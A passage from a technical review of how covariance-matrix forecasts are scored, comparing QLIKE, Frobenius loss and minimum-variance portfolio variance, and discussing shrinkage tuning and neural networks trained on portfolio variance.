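| Logarithmic Frobenius | 26% | 12% |

The correct model ranked first until the researchers built the proxy from returns over two hours or more, so a loss that is not robust can still rank models properly if the proxy is good. How good the proxy must be depends on how similar the models are. Even with a robust loss and perfect knowledge of Σ, 500 days were too few for the correct model, with estimated parameters, to win more than about half the time.

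### How QLIKE uses the inverse matrix

If returns are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix H, the probability density of the day's returns r, in logarithms and multiplied by −2, is

log|H| + r′H⁻¹r

plus a constant. This is QLIKE with the outer product rr′ as the proxy. The second term is large when the returns contain a big move in some combination of assets that the forecast treated as safe. The first term keeps a forecaster from avoiding that penalty by overstating every variance. Normality motivates the formula, but the ranking doesn't depend on it, since the expected score involves only the expected value of the proxy. To compute the second term without inverting H, a researcher can solve Hx = r and take r′x.

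The eigenvalues of H⁻¹Σ show which errors count. Each eigenvalue λ is the ratio of true to forecast variance for one combination of the assets, and the normalized loss is the sum over all p combinations of

λ − 1 − log λ.

Forecasting half the true variance of a combination gives a loss of 0.31, and forecasting double gives 0.19. When the forecast is off by a factor of ten, the loss is 6.70 if it is too low and 1.40 if it is too high. Laurent and colleagues point out that the loss penalizes underprediction heavily. This suits an investor who uses an optimizer, because the optimizer puts more weight on combinations whose risk the forecast understates.

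In the earlier two-asset example, the variances are 0.04 and 0.0625 and the covariance is 0.04. Every entry of forecast A is 1.5 times its true value, so both its ratios are 1/1.5, and its QLIKE is 0.14. Forecast B has a covariance of 0.048, ratios of 5.00 and 0.92, and a QLIKE of 2.39. Nearly all of that loss comes from the ratio of 5.00, which is for a position that holds one unit of asset 1 and shorts 0.8 units of asset 2. The position's true variance is 0.016, but its forecast variance is 0.0032.

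| Forecast | Error | Frobenius loss | Normalized QLIKE | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every entry 1.5 times too large | 0.047 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B | Covariance too high | 0.011 | 2.39 | 0.034 |
| C | Variance of asset 2 four times too large | 0.188 | 1.34 | 0 |
| D | Covariance and variance of asset 2 too high | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

QLIKE ranks A and B in the same order as this investor's portfolio results, while Frobenius loss reverses them. But QLIKE is also lower for D than for A or C, even though D is the only one of the three that leads to the wrong minimum-variance portfolio. This happens because QLIKE counts errors in every combination of assets, including those the investor will never hold.

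*Exponential Smoothing for Time Series of Random Objects* (Matsubara, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also measures relative errors when forecasting covariance matrices. The method smooths a series of covariance matrices along curved paths and chooses the smoothing parameter by minimizing an average squared distance. That squared distance is the sum of (log λ)² over the combinations, so the distance is 0.57 for forecast A and 1.61 for B, which ranks them in the same order as QLIKE does. The squared distance is not robust, however, because with a single asset it reduces to the log loss in the first table. The method estimates a different kind of average of the observed matrices, which need not equal the covariance matrix of returns.

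If the noise comes from normal returns with a constant covariance matrix, the best forecast under this loss is a multiple of Σ. This is because the distance doesn't change when a researcher replaces the assets with combinations of them. The assets can therefore be rewritten as uncorrelated combinations with equal variances, and the noise is then the same in every direction. A minimum-variance investor who used this forecast would choose the right portfolio and be wrong only about its risk. Real returns have uneven tails and changing volatility, so the bias may do more than rescale Σ.

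### Why the likelihood can find a difference sooner

Portfolio variance reduces each day's returns to one number per forecaster, whereas QLIKE uses the returns on p combinations of assets. The two criteria can therefore differ greatly in statistical power.

Suppose 100 assets are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The ratio of true to forecast variance is 1.1 for half of the assets and 0.9 for the rest. The portfolio weights are therefore 10% too large for the first half and 10% too small for the second, and regret is 1% of the lowest possible variance. If daily returns are normal, a test at the 5% level that uses QLIKE needs about 62 days of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing these forecasts from perfect ones. The same test using portfolio variance needs about 3,150 days, or more than 12 years.

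For small errors of this kind, QLIKE needs 2/p as many days as the portfolio criterion, where p is the number of assets. It therefore has no advantage with two assets but needs only one-fiftieth as many days with 100. Someone choosing between the two forecasters after a year of 250 days would pick the right one 78% of the time by portfolio variance and almost always by QLIKE. However, a wrong choice raises portfolio volatility by only 0.5%.

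Power helps only if both criteria favour the same forecaster. Suppose that, for the same 100 assets, forecaster X overstates every variance by 30%, while forecaster Y has ratios of 1.2 for half the assets and 0.8 for the others. X has no regret, and Y's is 4% of the lowest possible variance. But X's normalized QLIKE is 3.2 and Y's is 2.0, so after a year of data an investor who selects by QLIKE would choose Y more than 99.9% of the time, whereas one who selects by portfolio variance would choose X about 94% of the time.

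Patton and Sheppard tested power by simulation for a single asset, so their test did not cover portfolio variance. They compared six robust losses. QLIKE gives a percentage error the same weight at any level of volatility, two others give it less weight on turbulent days, and three, including squared error, give it more. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four cases they plotted, which combined samples of 100 or 250 days with daily or 30-minute returns. Averaged over the forecasts they tried, power peaked at or near QLIKE except in the smallest sample with daily returns. Squared error probably did worse because a few turbulent days dominate the average difference between two forecasters' losses. QLIKE divides each squared return by its forecast variance, which makes the days count more equally.

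### Studies that used both criteria to select models

The most direct evidence comes from Clements, Doolan and colleagues (2009) and Doolan's doctoral thesis (2011). *Evaluating multivariate volatility forecasts*, the 2009 paper, found that statistical scores were better at identifying the best forecasts than scores based on an investor's utility, which performed poorly. The thesis examined utility and portfolio variance separately. It showed analytically that QLIKE, squared error and portfolio variance can all identify the correct forecast, but that utility cannot. In simulations and tests with market data, QLIKE was the most effective at telling models apart, followed by portfolio variance and then squared error.

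Becker, Clements and colleagues (2015), in *Selecting volatility forecasting models for portfolio allocation purposes*, used several losses to distinguish between models and then applied the models to portfolio allocation. A likelihood-based loss outperformed the others, including those based on the portfolio application. Becker and colleagues conclude that the intended use of a forecast is not necessarily the most effective basis for choosing a model.

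The power calculation makes this surprising conclusion plausible. A backtest covers a limited number of days, so the forecaster with the lowest portfolio variance may have been lucky. A more precise score can therefore pick better portfolios even if it measures something slightly different. This advantage must shrink as the backtest gets longer, because portfolio variance eventually identifies the best forecaster for that portfolio and QLIKE may not.

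Two things make this evidence less decisive. Doolan wrote or co-wrote all three works, so they are not independent confirmations. Researchers also usually fit GARCH models by maximizing a Gaussian likelihood, which amounts to minimizing QLIKE on past returns, so selecting by QLIKE reuses the criterion by which those models were fitted. QLIKE might do less well among models fitted some other way. Doolan's ranking does, however, support the portfolio criterion over squared error, the usual element-wise alternative.

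*Comparing multivariate volatility forecasts by direct and indirect approaches*, by Amendola and Candila, reports that both approaches favored the same models in simulations that included GARCH models and models of realized covariances. The direct approach used four robust losses with proxies of decreasing quality. The indirect approach tested forecasts of value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a set fraction of days, by checking how often losses exceeded it and whether those days clustered. With a poor proxy, the direct approach picked out only one of the GARCH models. The agreement between the approaches is weak evidence about minimum-variance selection, since a forecast that is 1.5 times too large fails a value-at-risk test but passes a minimum-variance one.

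### Eight models and fifty American stocks

Capera Romero and Opschoor (2024), in *Realized Variances vs. Correlations*, report enough detail to compare the criteria on market data. They forecast covariance matrices for 30 and 50 liquid American stocks on 3,696 days from the end of 2004 to 2019, using five-minute returns to build the proxy. They re-estimated each model about once a year on the previous 1,000 days.

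Three of their models use only daily returns. BEKK smooths the whole matrix with the same parameters for every entry, and the other two combine GARCH volatilities with constant correlations (CCC) or dynamic ones (DCC). Two more use the same correlation models but add realized variances to each stock's volatility forecast. The last three forecast the full realized covariance matrix. CAW smooths it, HEAVY-GAS smooths it while limiting the influence of extreme observations, and HAR-DRD forecasts variances and correlations separately, using averages over the past day, week and month.

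The table gives results for daily covariance forecasts for 30 stocks. Realized volatility is the average of the portfolio's daily volatilities computed from the five-minute proxy, and the last column is the standard deviation of the portfolio's daily returns. Both are annualized.

| Model | Frobenius loss | QLIKE | Realized portfolio volatility | Standard deviation of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
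| BEKK | 35.1 | 53.5 | 10.52% | 11.73% |
| CCC, daily returns | 34.4 | 34.0 | 9.61% | 10.78% |
| DCC, daily returns | 33.9 | 35.1 | 9.60% | 10.84% |
| CCC, realized variances | 29.5 | 31.8 | 9.18% | 10.59% |
| DCC, realized variances | 29.1 | 32.8 | 9.15% | 10.60% |
| CAW | 27.9 | 30.8 | 8.44% | 9.91% |
| HEAVY-GAS | 28.4 | 30.8 | 8.35% | 9.95% |
| HAR-DRD | 26.6 | 30.6 | 8.53% | 10.03% |

All the criteria rank the three groups in the same order, so a researcher deciding whether to buy five-minute data would reach the same conclusion with any of them. The criteria disagree about the models within the groups. HAR-DRD has the lowest Frobenius loss and is the only model in the 95% model confidence set for that loss. HEAVY-GAS is the only model in the set for realized portfolio volatility, while the QLIKE set contains CAW, HEAVY-GAS and HAR-DRD. The portfolio criterion produced a smaller set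 than QLIKE here, which shows that QLIKE's extra power against some errors does not guarantee a smaller set of models.

Frobenius loss can favor a model that produces riskier portfolios, as it does with BEKK. On daily forecasts, BEKK's Frobenius loss is only 2% higher than that of CCC with daily returns, and it is lower on weekly forecasts (151.8 against 153.7) and monthly forecasts (659 against 691). Yet on weekly forecasts BEKK has a higher QLIKE, 101.0 against 82.8, and its portfolio has a higher realized volatility, 10.65% against 9.92%. BEKK's daily portfolios also hold short positions worth 65% of the portfolio on average, compared with 39% for CCC. The likely cause is that BEKK understates the risk of some long-short combinations, an error that hardly changes the entries of the covariance matrix but greatly changes its inverse.

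Capera Romero and Opschoor's main statistical finding is that most of the gain from five-minute data comes from better variances rather than better correlations, but the share depends on how the forecasts are scored. For daily forecasts of 30 stocks, they attribute 74% of the fall in Frobenius loss and 60% of the fall in QLIKE to realized variances. Applying their formula to realized portfolio volatility gives only 38%. For weekly forecasts, the three shares are 71%, 51% and 42%. A minimum-variance investor therefore gains more from better correlations, even though an element-wise loss makes variances look more important.

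The statistical scores have two problems. Capera Romero and Opschoor cite Laurent and colleagues in support of their losses, but they average the unsquared Frobenius loss, which isn't robust. With five-minute returns the distortion is probably small. The more serious problem is that their Stein and QLIKE rankings conflict. For daily forecasts, DCC with realized variances ranks first under Stein loss but fifth under QLIKE. The two rankings should be identical, because the formulas given for the losses differ only by a term that doesn't involve the forecast. At least one set of numbers must therefore come from a different formula. The QLIKE figures pass a simple check. A weekly covariance matrix is about five times a daily one, which should raise QLIKE for 30 stocks by 30 × log 5, or about 48, and HAR-DRD's rises by 49.

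The proxy may also favour the models that forecast it. Averaged over horizons and portfolio sizes, HEAVY-GAS reduced realized portfolio volatility by 9.2% compared with CCC using realized variances, but reduced the standard deviation of portfolio returns by only 2.8%. Stocks do not all trade at the same moment, which biases covariances measured over short intervals towards zero. A model fitted to realized covariances reproduces this bias, and scores better when it is evaluated against the same realized covariances. Robust losses do not correct for this, because they require an unbiased proxy. The standard deviation of portfolio returns does not need such a proxy, so it is a useful additional check, though a noisier one.

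### Why utility is a poor score for covariance forecasts

Capera Romero and Opschoor also calculated what an investor would pay to switch models, and this nearly reverses their ranking by volatility. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 would give up 396 basis points a year to switch from HAR-DRD to CCC using realized variances, even though the CCC portfolio is more volatile.

Almost all of that figure comes from the difference in average return. The CCC portfolio earned 11.20% a year and the HAR-DRD portfolio 7.18%, a difference of 402 basis points. The CCC portfolio's higher variance lowers the figure by only six basis points for this investor. With a risk aversion of 10 it lowers it by 58, which leaves 344, the figure in the paper. Capera Romero and Opschoor conclude that modelling changes in correlations brings no economic gain, but neither model forecasts returns, so their evidence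 mostly reflects which portfolios happened to hold the stocks that rose.

This explains why Clements and colleagues found that utility is poor at identifying good covariance forecasts. Their result does not apply to portfolio variance, which does not depend on average returns, so it is not a reason to distrust economic evaluation as a whole, though it is sometimes used as one.

### The same winner, with different margins

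Several studies find that the same model does best on both kinds of score. Alves, de Brito and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Large Realized Covariance Matrices*, forecast daily matrices for 430 stocks that stayed in the S&P 500 throughout the sample. Their model splits each matrix into a few common factors and a remainder in which only stocks of the same sector are correlated. Its forecast error was 15% lower than that of a random walk, which uses today's matrix as tomorrow's forecast. Its minimum-variance portfolio was nearly 40% less volatile than the random walk's and more than 25% less volatile than the next-best method's.

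The portfolio improves more, as one would expect given that its weights depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a single day's realized matrix for hundreds of stocks, many combinations of stocks have almost no measured risk, and an optimizer gives them large weights. Imposing factors and sectors removes those combinations, but they contribute little to the entries of the matrix, so an element-wise score improves much less. Judging the model only by the 15% improvement in that score would greatly underestimate its value to an investor.

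In Johansson and colleagues' comparison of their smoothing method with DCC, the portfolio margin is the smaller of the two. Harris and Nguyen found that long-memory models did better on both statistical and portfolio scores at longer horizons. These comparisons differ in assets, proxies and horizons, so counting how often the two criteria agree would not give a meaningful rate.

### When two valid losses disagree

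All robust losses rank the true covariance matrix first, but they can rank real models differently. Laurent and colleagues distinguish robustness from agreement between losses. A robust loss gives the same ranking whether the proxy is noisy or perfect, but this does not guarantee that another robust loss will give that ranking too.

Andrew Patton's 2020 article *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* explains when the choice of loss matters, for forecasts of any kind. If two forecasters use correct models with no estimation error, and one has all the other's information and more, every valid loss ranks them the same way. The ranking can depend on the loss if a model is wrong, its parameters contain estimation error, or each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. At least one of these conditions nearly always applies to covariance forecasters. Patton advises anyone who commissions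 forecasts to announce the exact loss in advance.

Squared error and QLIKE can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose an asset has a variance of 1 on nine days out of ten and 9 on the tenth. One forecaster overstates the variance by 20% on calm days and is right on turbulent ones. Another is right on calm days and overstates it by 20% on turbulent ones. The first has the lower average squared error (0.036 against 0.324), but the second has the lower average normalized QLIKE (0.0016 against 0.0141). For a given percentage error, squared error grows with the square of the day's variance, while QLIKE stays the same.

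Portfolio variance lies between the two. The regret from a given set of percentage errors is proportional to that day's variance, so if these forecasters' errors concerned relative risks rather than the overall level, the nine calm days together would count as much as the one turbulent day. An investor who cares about the total variance of returns over several years has reason to use exactly this weighting, while one who resets risk to the same level every day has reason to use a weighting closer to QLIKE's.

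When QLIKE and portfolio variance favour different forecasters, the first thing to check is the overall level of the forecasts. Multiplying a forecast by the average of r′H⁻¹r/p over past days corrects its level without changing its minimum-variance weights. If the correction is exact, the normalized loss becomes

p log[tr(H⁻¹Σ)/p] − log|H⁻¹Σ|.

In the example with 100 assets, this reduces X's loss from 3.2 to zero and leaves Y's at 2.0, so QLIKE now ranks X ahead of Y, as the portfolio comparison does. Estimating the factor on past data avoids using hindsight in the comparison.

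Even after the level is corrected, QLIKE and a test on the minimum-variance portfolio can still rank forecasts differently. For the two-asset forecasts B and C, the correction lowers B's loss from 2.39 to 0.65 and C's from 1.34 to 1.05, so QLIKE ranks B higher. But C gives the right minimum-variance portfolio, because its error is in the variance of an asset that this portfolio does not hold, while B gives a much worse one. Only a test on that portfolio can show that C's error is harmless there.

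## Forecasts fitted to portfolio variance

An investor who will hold only minimum-variance portfolios can use portfolio variance to fit a covariance forecaster as well as to test its forecasts. The aim is to fit the forecaster so that its remaining errors add little to the portfolio's variance. Methods range from adjusting one number, the amount of shrinkage, to training a neural network with thousands of parameters.

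### Choosing the shrinkage by cross-validation

Linear shrinkage forecasts the matrix

H = sT + (1 − s)C,

where C is the sample matrix, T is a stable target and s is a number between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf's original formula for s aims at the lowest expected squared Frobenius loss. Cross-validation instead tries many values of s on data held back from the estimation. Husmann and colleagues did this every month, inside a two-year estimation window:

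1. Estimate H from 12 months of returns for each of 1,000 values of s.
2. Build the minimum-variance portfolio from each H and record its daily returns over the next month.
3. Move forward a month and repeat, until there are 12 test months.
4. Choose the s whose portfolios had the lowest variance over all the test months, and re-estimate H from the full two years.

They scored the portfolio on a month after the window, so that month did not affect the choice. They then repeated the exercise with squared forecast error instead of portfolio variance, and tuned three other kinds of estimator by each criterion. The table gives portfolio volatilities for 250 stocks with short sales allowed.

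| Estimator | Original rule | Tuned on squared error | Tuned on portfolio variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear shrinkage towards equal variances and no correlation | 10.74% | 11.20% | 10.19% |
| Linear shrinkage towards equal correlations | 10.60% | 10.83% | 10.25% |
| Graphical lasso | 10.17% | 10.99% | 10.08% |
| POET | 10.41% | 10.54% | 10.44% |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 10.20% | 10.20% | 10.21% |

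This is unusually clean evidence against element-wise losses, because within each row the data and the type of estimator are the same and only the tuning criterion changes. In the first row, tuning on squared error gave a 5% lower squared forecast error than tuning on portfolio variance. But the portfolio was one percentage point more volatile, and its monthly turnover was 1.35 instead of 0.50. With 50 stocks, the difference in volatility was only 0.15 points.

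Not all of that gap comes from using Frobenius loss, because the original rule also targets Frobenius loss and gave 10.74%. Husmann and colleagues blame noise in the realized matrices, each computed from about 21 days of returns on 250 stocks. Nearly half of the gap may therefore come from choosing s badly, which a better proxy might fix.

The graphical lasso's original rule chooses the tuning parameter by a penalised likelihood. The resulting portfolio volatility was within 0.09 points of that from tuning on portfolio variance, while tuning on squared error gave much higher volatility than either. This fits the finding of Clements, Doolan and colleagues that likelihood-based scores work well for choosing models for portfolios.

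Tuning on portfolio variance did not improve POET or nonlinear shrinkage. Nonlinear shrinkage had little room to improve because its adjustable parameter, a smoothing bandwidth, hardly affects the result.

The choice of s is also imprecise. Twelve test months contain about 252 daily returns, and if two candidate portfolios have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the gap between their volatilities is about 0.9%. As expected, the chosen s jumped from month to month. When short sales were banned, tuning on portfolio variance reduced the volatility in the first row by only 0.02 points and raised monthly turnover from 0.21 to 0.26.

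Cross-validation doesn't by itself fit a forecast to a portfolio. In *Large Non-Stationary Noisy Covariance Matrices*, Tan and Zohren (2020) estimate eigenvectors on one part of the data and measure the variance along each one on the days left out. Each eigenvector's new eigenvalue is the average of its variances across the splits. This procedure estimates the eigenvalues that minimize Frobenius loss, and it doesn't use a portfolio.

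### How much hindsight is in the optimal eigenvalues

Without any tuning, nonlinear shrinkage matches the best version of linear shrinkage in the table, so it is a serious alternative to forecasts fitted directly to portfolio variance. Ledoit and Wolf first derived it for the Frobenius norm in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) and later from a portfolio objective.

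Bongiorno and Challet called it far from optimal, but their benchmark was the set of eigenvalues that hindsight would have chosen. The way they found those eigenvalues shows how demanding this benchmark is. Let vₖ be the eigenvectors from past returns, cₖ the sum of the entries of vₖ, and ζₖ one over the eigenvalue to be chosen. The minimum-variance weights are

w = Σₖ ζₖcₖvₖ, with Σₖ ζₖcₖ² = 1.

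The weights are linear in ζ, so the realized variance is quadratic in ζ and a standard optimiser can find the exact minimum. But there are as many ζs as weights, so without the requirement that eigenvalues be positive, the ζs could reproduce any fully invested portfolio (as long as no cₖ is zero), including the one with the lowest realized variance.

The benchmark can therefore fit the test data with much of the freedom that perfect foresight would allow. When the test window is shorter than the number of stocks, some portfolios have a realized variance of exactly zero, and an optimiser with hindsight can exploit this. Bongiorno and Challet removed this artefact by keeping the eigenvalues in their original order. Testing whether anyone can beat nonlinear shrinkage in practice requires forecasts that use only past data.

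### Passing the gradient through the weight formula

Decision-focused learning trains a model on the outcome of the decision made using its forecasts. Suppose a model with parameters θ turns past returns into a covariance forecast H. In each training step, the researcher computes the portfolio weights ŵ from H and then the portfolio variance v = ŵ′Sŵ, where S is the realized covariance matrix of the following period. The researcher then changes θ slightly to reduce v.

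This requires the derivative of v with respect to H. A small change dH in the forecast changes its inverse by −H⁻¹dH H⁻¹, so the weights change by

dŵ = −(I − ŵ1′)H⁻¹ dH ŵ.

This is the formula that Fonseca uses for the effect of a small error, taken at the forecast instead of the true matrix. Since dv = 2ŵ′S dŵ,

dv = −2g′ dH ŵ, where g = H⁻¹(Sŵ − v1).

The gradient with respect to H is the symmetric matrix −(gŵ′ + ŵg′), and the chain rule carries it into the model:

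new θ = θ − η Σᵢⱼ (∂v/∂hᵢⱼ)(∂hᵢⱼ/∂θ),

where η is the learning rate. If the portfolio was already the best one for that period, every entry of Sŵ equals v, so g is zero and the model stays as it is.

Suppose we take one step from forecast B in the earlier example, with its two variances and covariance as the parameters, the true matrix as S, and η = 0.0001. The derivatives of v are −19.0 and −10.5 with respect to the variances and +29.5 with respect to the covariance.

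| | True value | Forecast B | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of asset 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0419 |
| Variance of asset 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 |
| Covariance | 0.0400 | 0.0480 | 0.0451 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.0341 | 0.0009 |

Regret falls by 97%, but the step also makes two correct entries wrong. B understated the risk of the spread between the two assets. Raising either variance or lowering the covariance corrects this, and portfolio variance contains no information about which of the three numbers was wrong.

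The gradient is also small near the optimum, because portfolio variance is flat there. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports noisy or vanishing gradients for this reason and trains on a weighted average of a decision loss and a prediction loss. The paper forecasts returns, but the same weighted loss would suit covariances, where the prediction loss would also keep the individual entries close to their true values.

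### Networks trained on the portfolio

In *Estimating Covariance for Global Minimum Variance Portfolio*, Kim, Tae and Lee trained two versions of a simple linear network, one on regret and one on mean squared error. Regret differs from realized variance only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so its gradient is the one above. They trained both versions on data from 2010 to 2018, and both forecast from the previous 21 days of returns. The table gives average volatilities for 21-day holding periods from March 2021 to December 2023.

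| Forecaster | 100 large American stocks | 49 industry portfolios | 18 Dow stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.50% | 17.32% | 15.04% |
| Network trained on squared error | 15.49% | 17.30% | 15.01% |
| Sample matrix | 13.82% | 14.68% | 17.68% |
| Best shrinkage estimator | 13.17% | 13.01% | 13.70% |
| Network trained on regret | 12.19% | 12.23% | 12.30% |

The gap between the two networks is weaker evidence against squared error than it looks, because the squared-error network is a poor baseline. Its portfolios were almost equally weighted. Kim and colleagues attribute this to squared error concentrating on the large diagonal entries and leaving the correlations nearly uniform. But uniform correlations produce equal weights only if the forecast variances are nearly equal too, so the network must have failed to predict the variances, which are the entries squared error emphasises.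 Its training may simply have gone wrong.

The shrinkage estimators had a different handicap, because they used only 21 days of returns, whereas the network's parameters could store information from eight years of training data. That information seems to have included which stocks had low volatility. Kim and colleagues compared the five stocks with the lowest volatility in the training period with the five largest holdings in the test period, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the 100 stocks, the network scored 0.78 and the best shrinkage estimator 0.08. A shrinkage matrix estimated from several years of data would have been a fairer comparison. Kim and colleagues also chose the 100 stocks by their market value in April 2025, after the test had ended.

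The "true" matrix is the realized covariance matrix for the holding period. With 100 stocks and 21 days, that matrix is singular, so some portfolio had zero realized variance, and regret is measured from that level, which nobody could have reached in practice. This doesn't affect the training, but the regret figures can't be used to judge how close the network came to the best attainable portfolio. Fonseca adds that work of this kind has no theory of when the learned estimator converges to the right portfolio.

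Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2025) tested their network much more carefully in *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks*. The network keeps the sample eigenvectors and learns how much weight to give each past day, how to adjust each stock's volatility and how to shrink the eigenvalues. They trained a new version for each year from 2000, using only earlier data, and chose the stocks using only information available on each date. They trained it on groups of 50 to 350 stocks, but it also worked on 1,000 without retraining. Its portfolios had lower realized volatility than those of the best competitors, including nonlinear shrinkage.

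The network learned a fairly simple method. It gives half the weight to the most recent 40% of days, so the weights decline much more slowly than in most exponential smoothing. It also compresses all but the largest eigenvalues into a narrow range that hardly depends on which stocks it receives, so most of the spectrum is close to a fixed correction learned from history.

Bongiorno and Villassero (2026), in *End-to-End Neural Shrinkage of Indefinite Pairwise Correlation Matrices*, extended the design to up to 1,500 stocks, including recently listed ones. They trained it on unrestricted portfolios and tested it on data from 2000 to 2025, using portfolios without short sales and accounting for trading costs. The resulting portfolios had a volatility of 11.17%, compared with 14.08% for the next-best estimator, 15.54% for nonlinear shrinkage and 20.90% for equal weights.

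A gap of almost three points is surprising because a ban on short sales usually narrows the differences between estimators' results. Part of the gap probably comes from the data used for the competing estimators. Bongiorno and Villassero applied nonlinear shrinkage only to days on which every stock had a return. About 3.5% of the stocks in their sample, or some 50 out of 1,500, had less than a year of history, so the nonlinear estimate typically used less than a year of returns for every stock. None of the competing estimators gave recent days more weight, as the network could learn to do, and none was a dynamic model such as DCC. Because of these differences, the result is only weak evidence that the training loss explains the network's advantage, though it is good evidence that the network works.

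Independent replication is scarce. Bongiorno is an author of three of the works described here, and *Neural Network-Driven Volatility Drag Mitigation under Aggressive Leverage* (2026) uses the same network design and the same loss.

### Adding expected returns

*Decision-Focused Covariance Hybrid for Portfolio Optimization* (Wang and Wang, 2026) moves from minimum-variance portfolios to ones that also use return forecasts. It mixes a three-factor covariance matrix with one from a neural network, whose return and covariance forecasts are trained together to maximise the Sharpe ratio. On 500 large American stocks, with short sales banned, a mixture with 80% of the learned matrix had a Sharpe ratio of 0.849, compared with 0.803 for the factor matrix alone and 0.527 for the learned matrix alone.

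The difference between 0.849 and 0.803 is not statistically significant. The 80% mixture was also the one that did best on the test data, although Wang and Wang could have chosen a mixture using the validation period for each of the 25 test periods. The mixture's portfolio was more volatile than the factor matrix's, 11.3% against 9.5%, so its higher ratio came entirely from higher returns.

The learned matrix is hardly a covariance forecast. In one training run, its off-diagonal entries had almost no correlation with the sample covariances. With the return forecasts held fixed, it predicted a volatility of about 3.3% for its own portfolio, but the realized volatility was 20.2%. Training on the Sharpe ratio allows this because an odd covariance matrix can make up for a poor return forecast, and the loss depends only on the two together. The theorem that supports comparing portfolio variances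 does not cover this case.

### Scoring a model on the loss it was trained on

A model fitted to portfolio variance has an advantage when forecasts are scored on portfolio variance. Some of that advantage can come from overfitting and will disappear on new data, but the rest will persist however much new data is used.

Suppose a model for the two assets in the gradient example can only produce covariance matrices with zero correlation. Fitting it by squared error or QLIKE gets both variances right, and the resulting portfolio has 61% in asset 1 and a volatility of 20.8%. Fitting it to portfolio variance pushes the forecast variance of asset 2 towards infinity, because that moves all the money into asset 1 and reduces volatility to 20.0%, the lowest possible. On fresh data from the same market, the second fit will still produce the lower portfolio variance, even though its forecast for asset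 2 is absurd.

An investor who needs only the portfolio that a forecast was fitted to should be happy to use that forecast. But the forecast's lower portfolio variance is not evidence that it predicts covariances better, just as a good QLIKE is not evidence for a GARCH model whose parameters were chosen by maximum likelihood. In Husmann and colleagues' test of linear shrinkage with 250 stocks, tuning to each criterion gave the best score on that criterion.

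To test whether the training loss caused an improvement, a researcher should train the same model twice on the same data, changing only the loss. The researcher should make all other choices, such as the learning rate or the share of a learned matrix in a mixture, using a validation period that ends before the test begins. The test should include at least one score that neither version was trained on. If the two losses were portfolio variance and squared error, that score can be QLIKE, which would immediately reveal the infinite variance in the example. If they were portfolio variance and QLIKE, the score can come from hedging each asset with the others.

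Bongiorno and Villassero trained their neural network with short sales allowed and tested it with short sales banned. This shows that the learned matrix is useful under constraints other than those used in training. But their significance test, which kept only the neural network at 99.9% confidence, uses squared portfolio returns, essentially the loss that the network minimised.

Their network also rescales its volatilities so their mean square is always one. Its matrix therefore contains no forecast of the level of risk. Anyone who wants to score it by QLIKE or check its calibration must first estimate that level from past returns.
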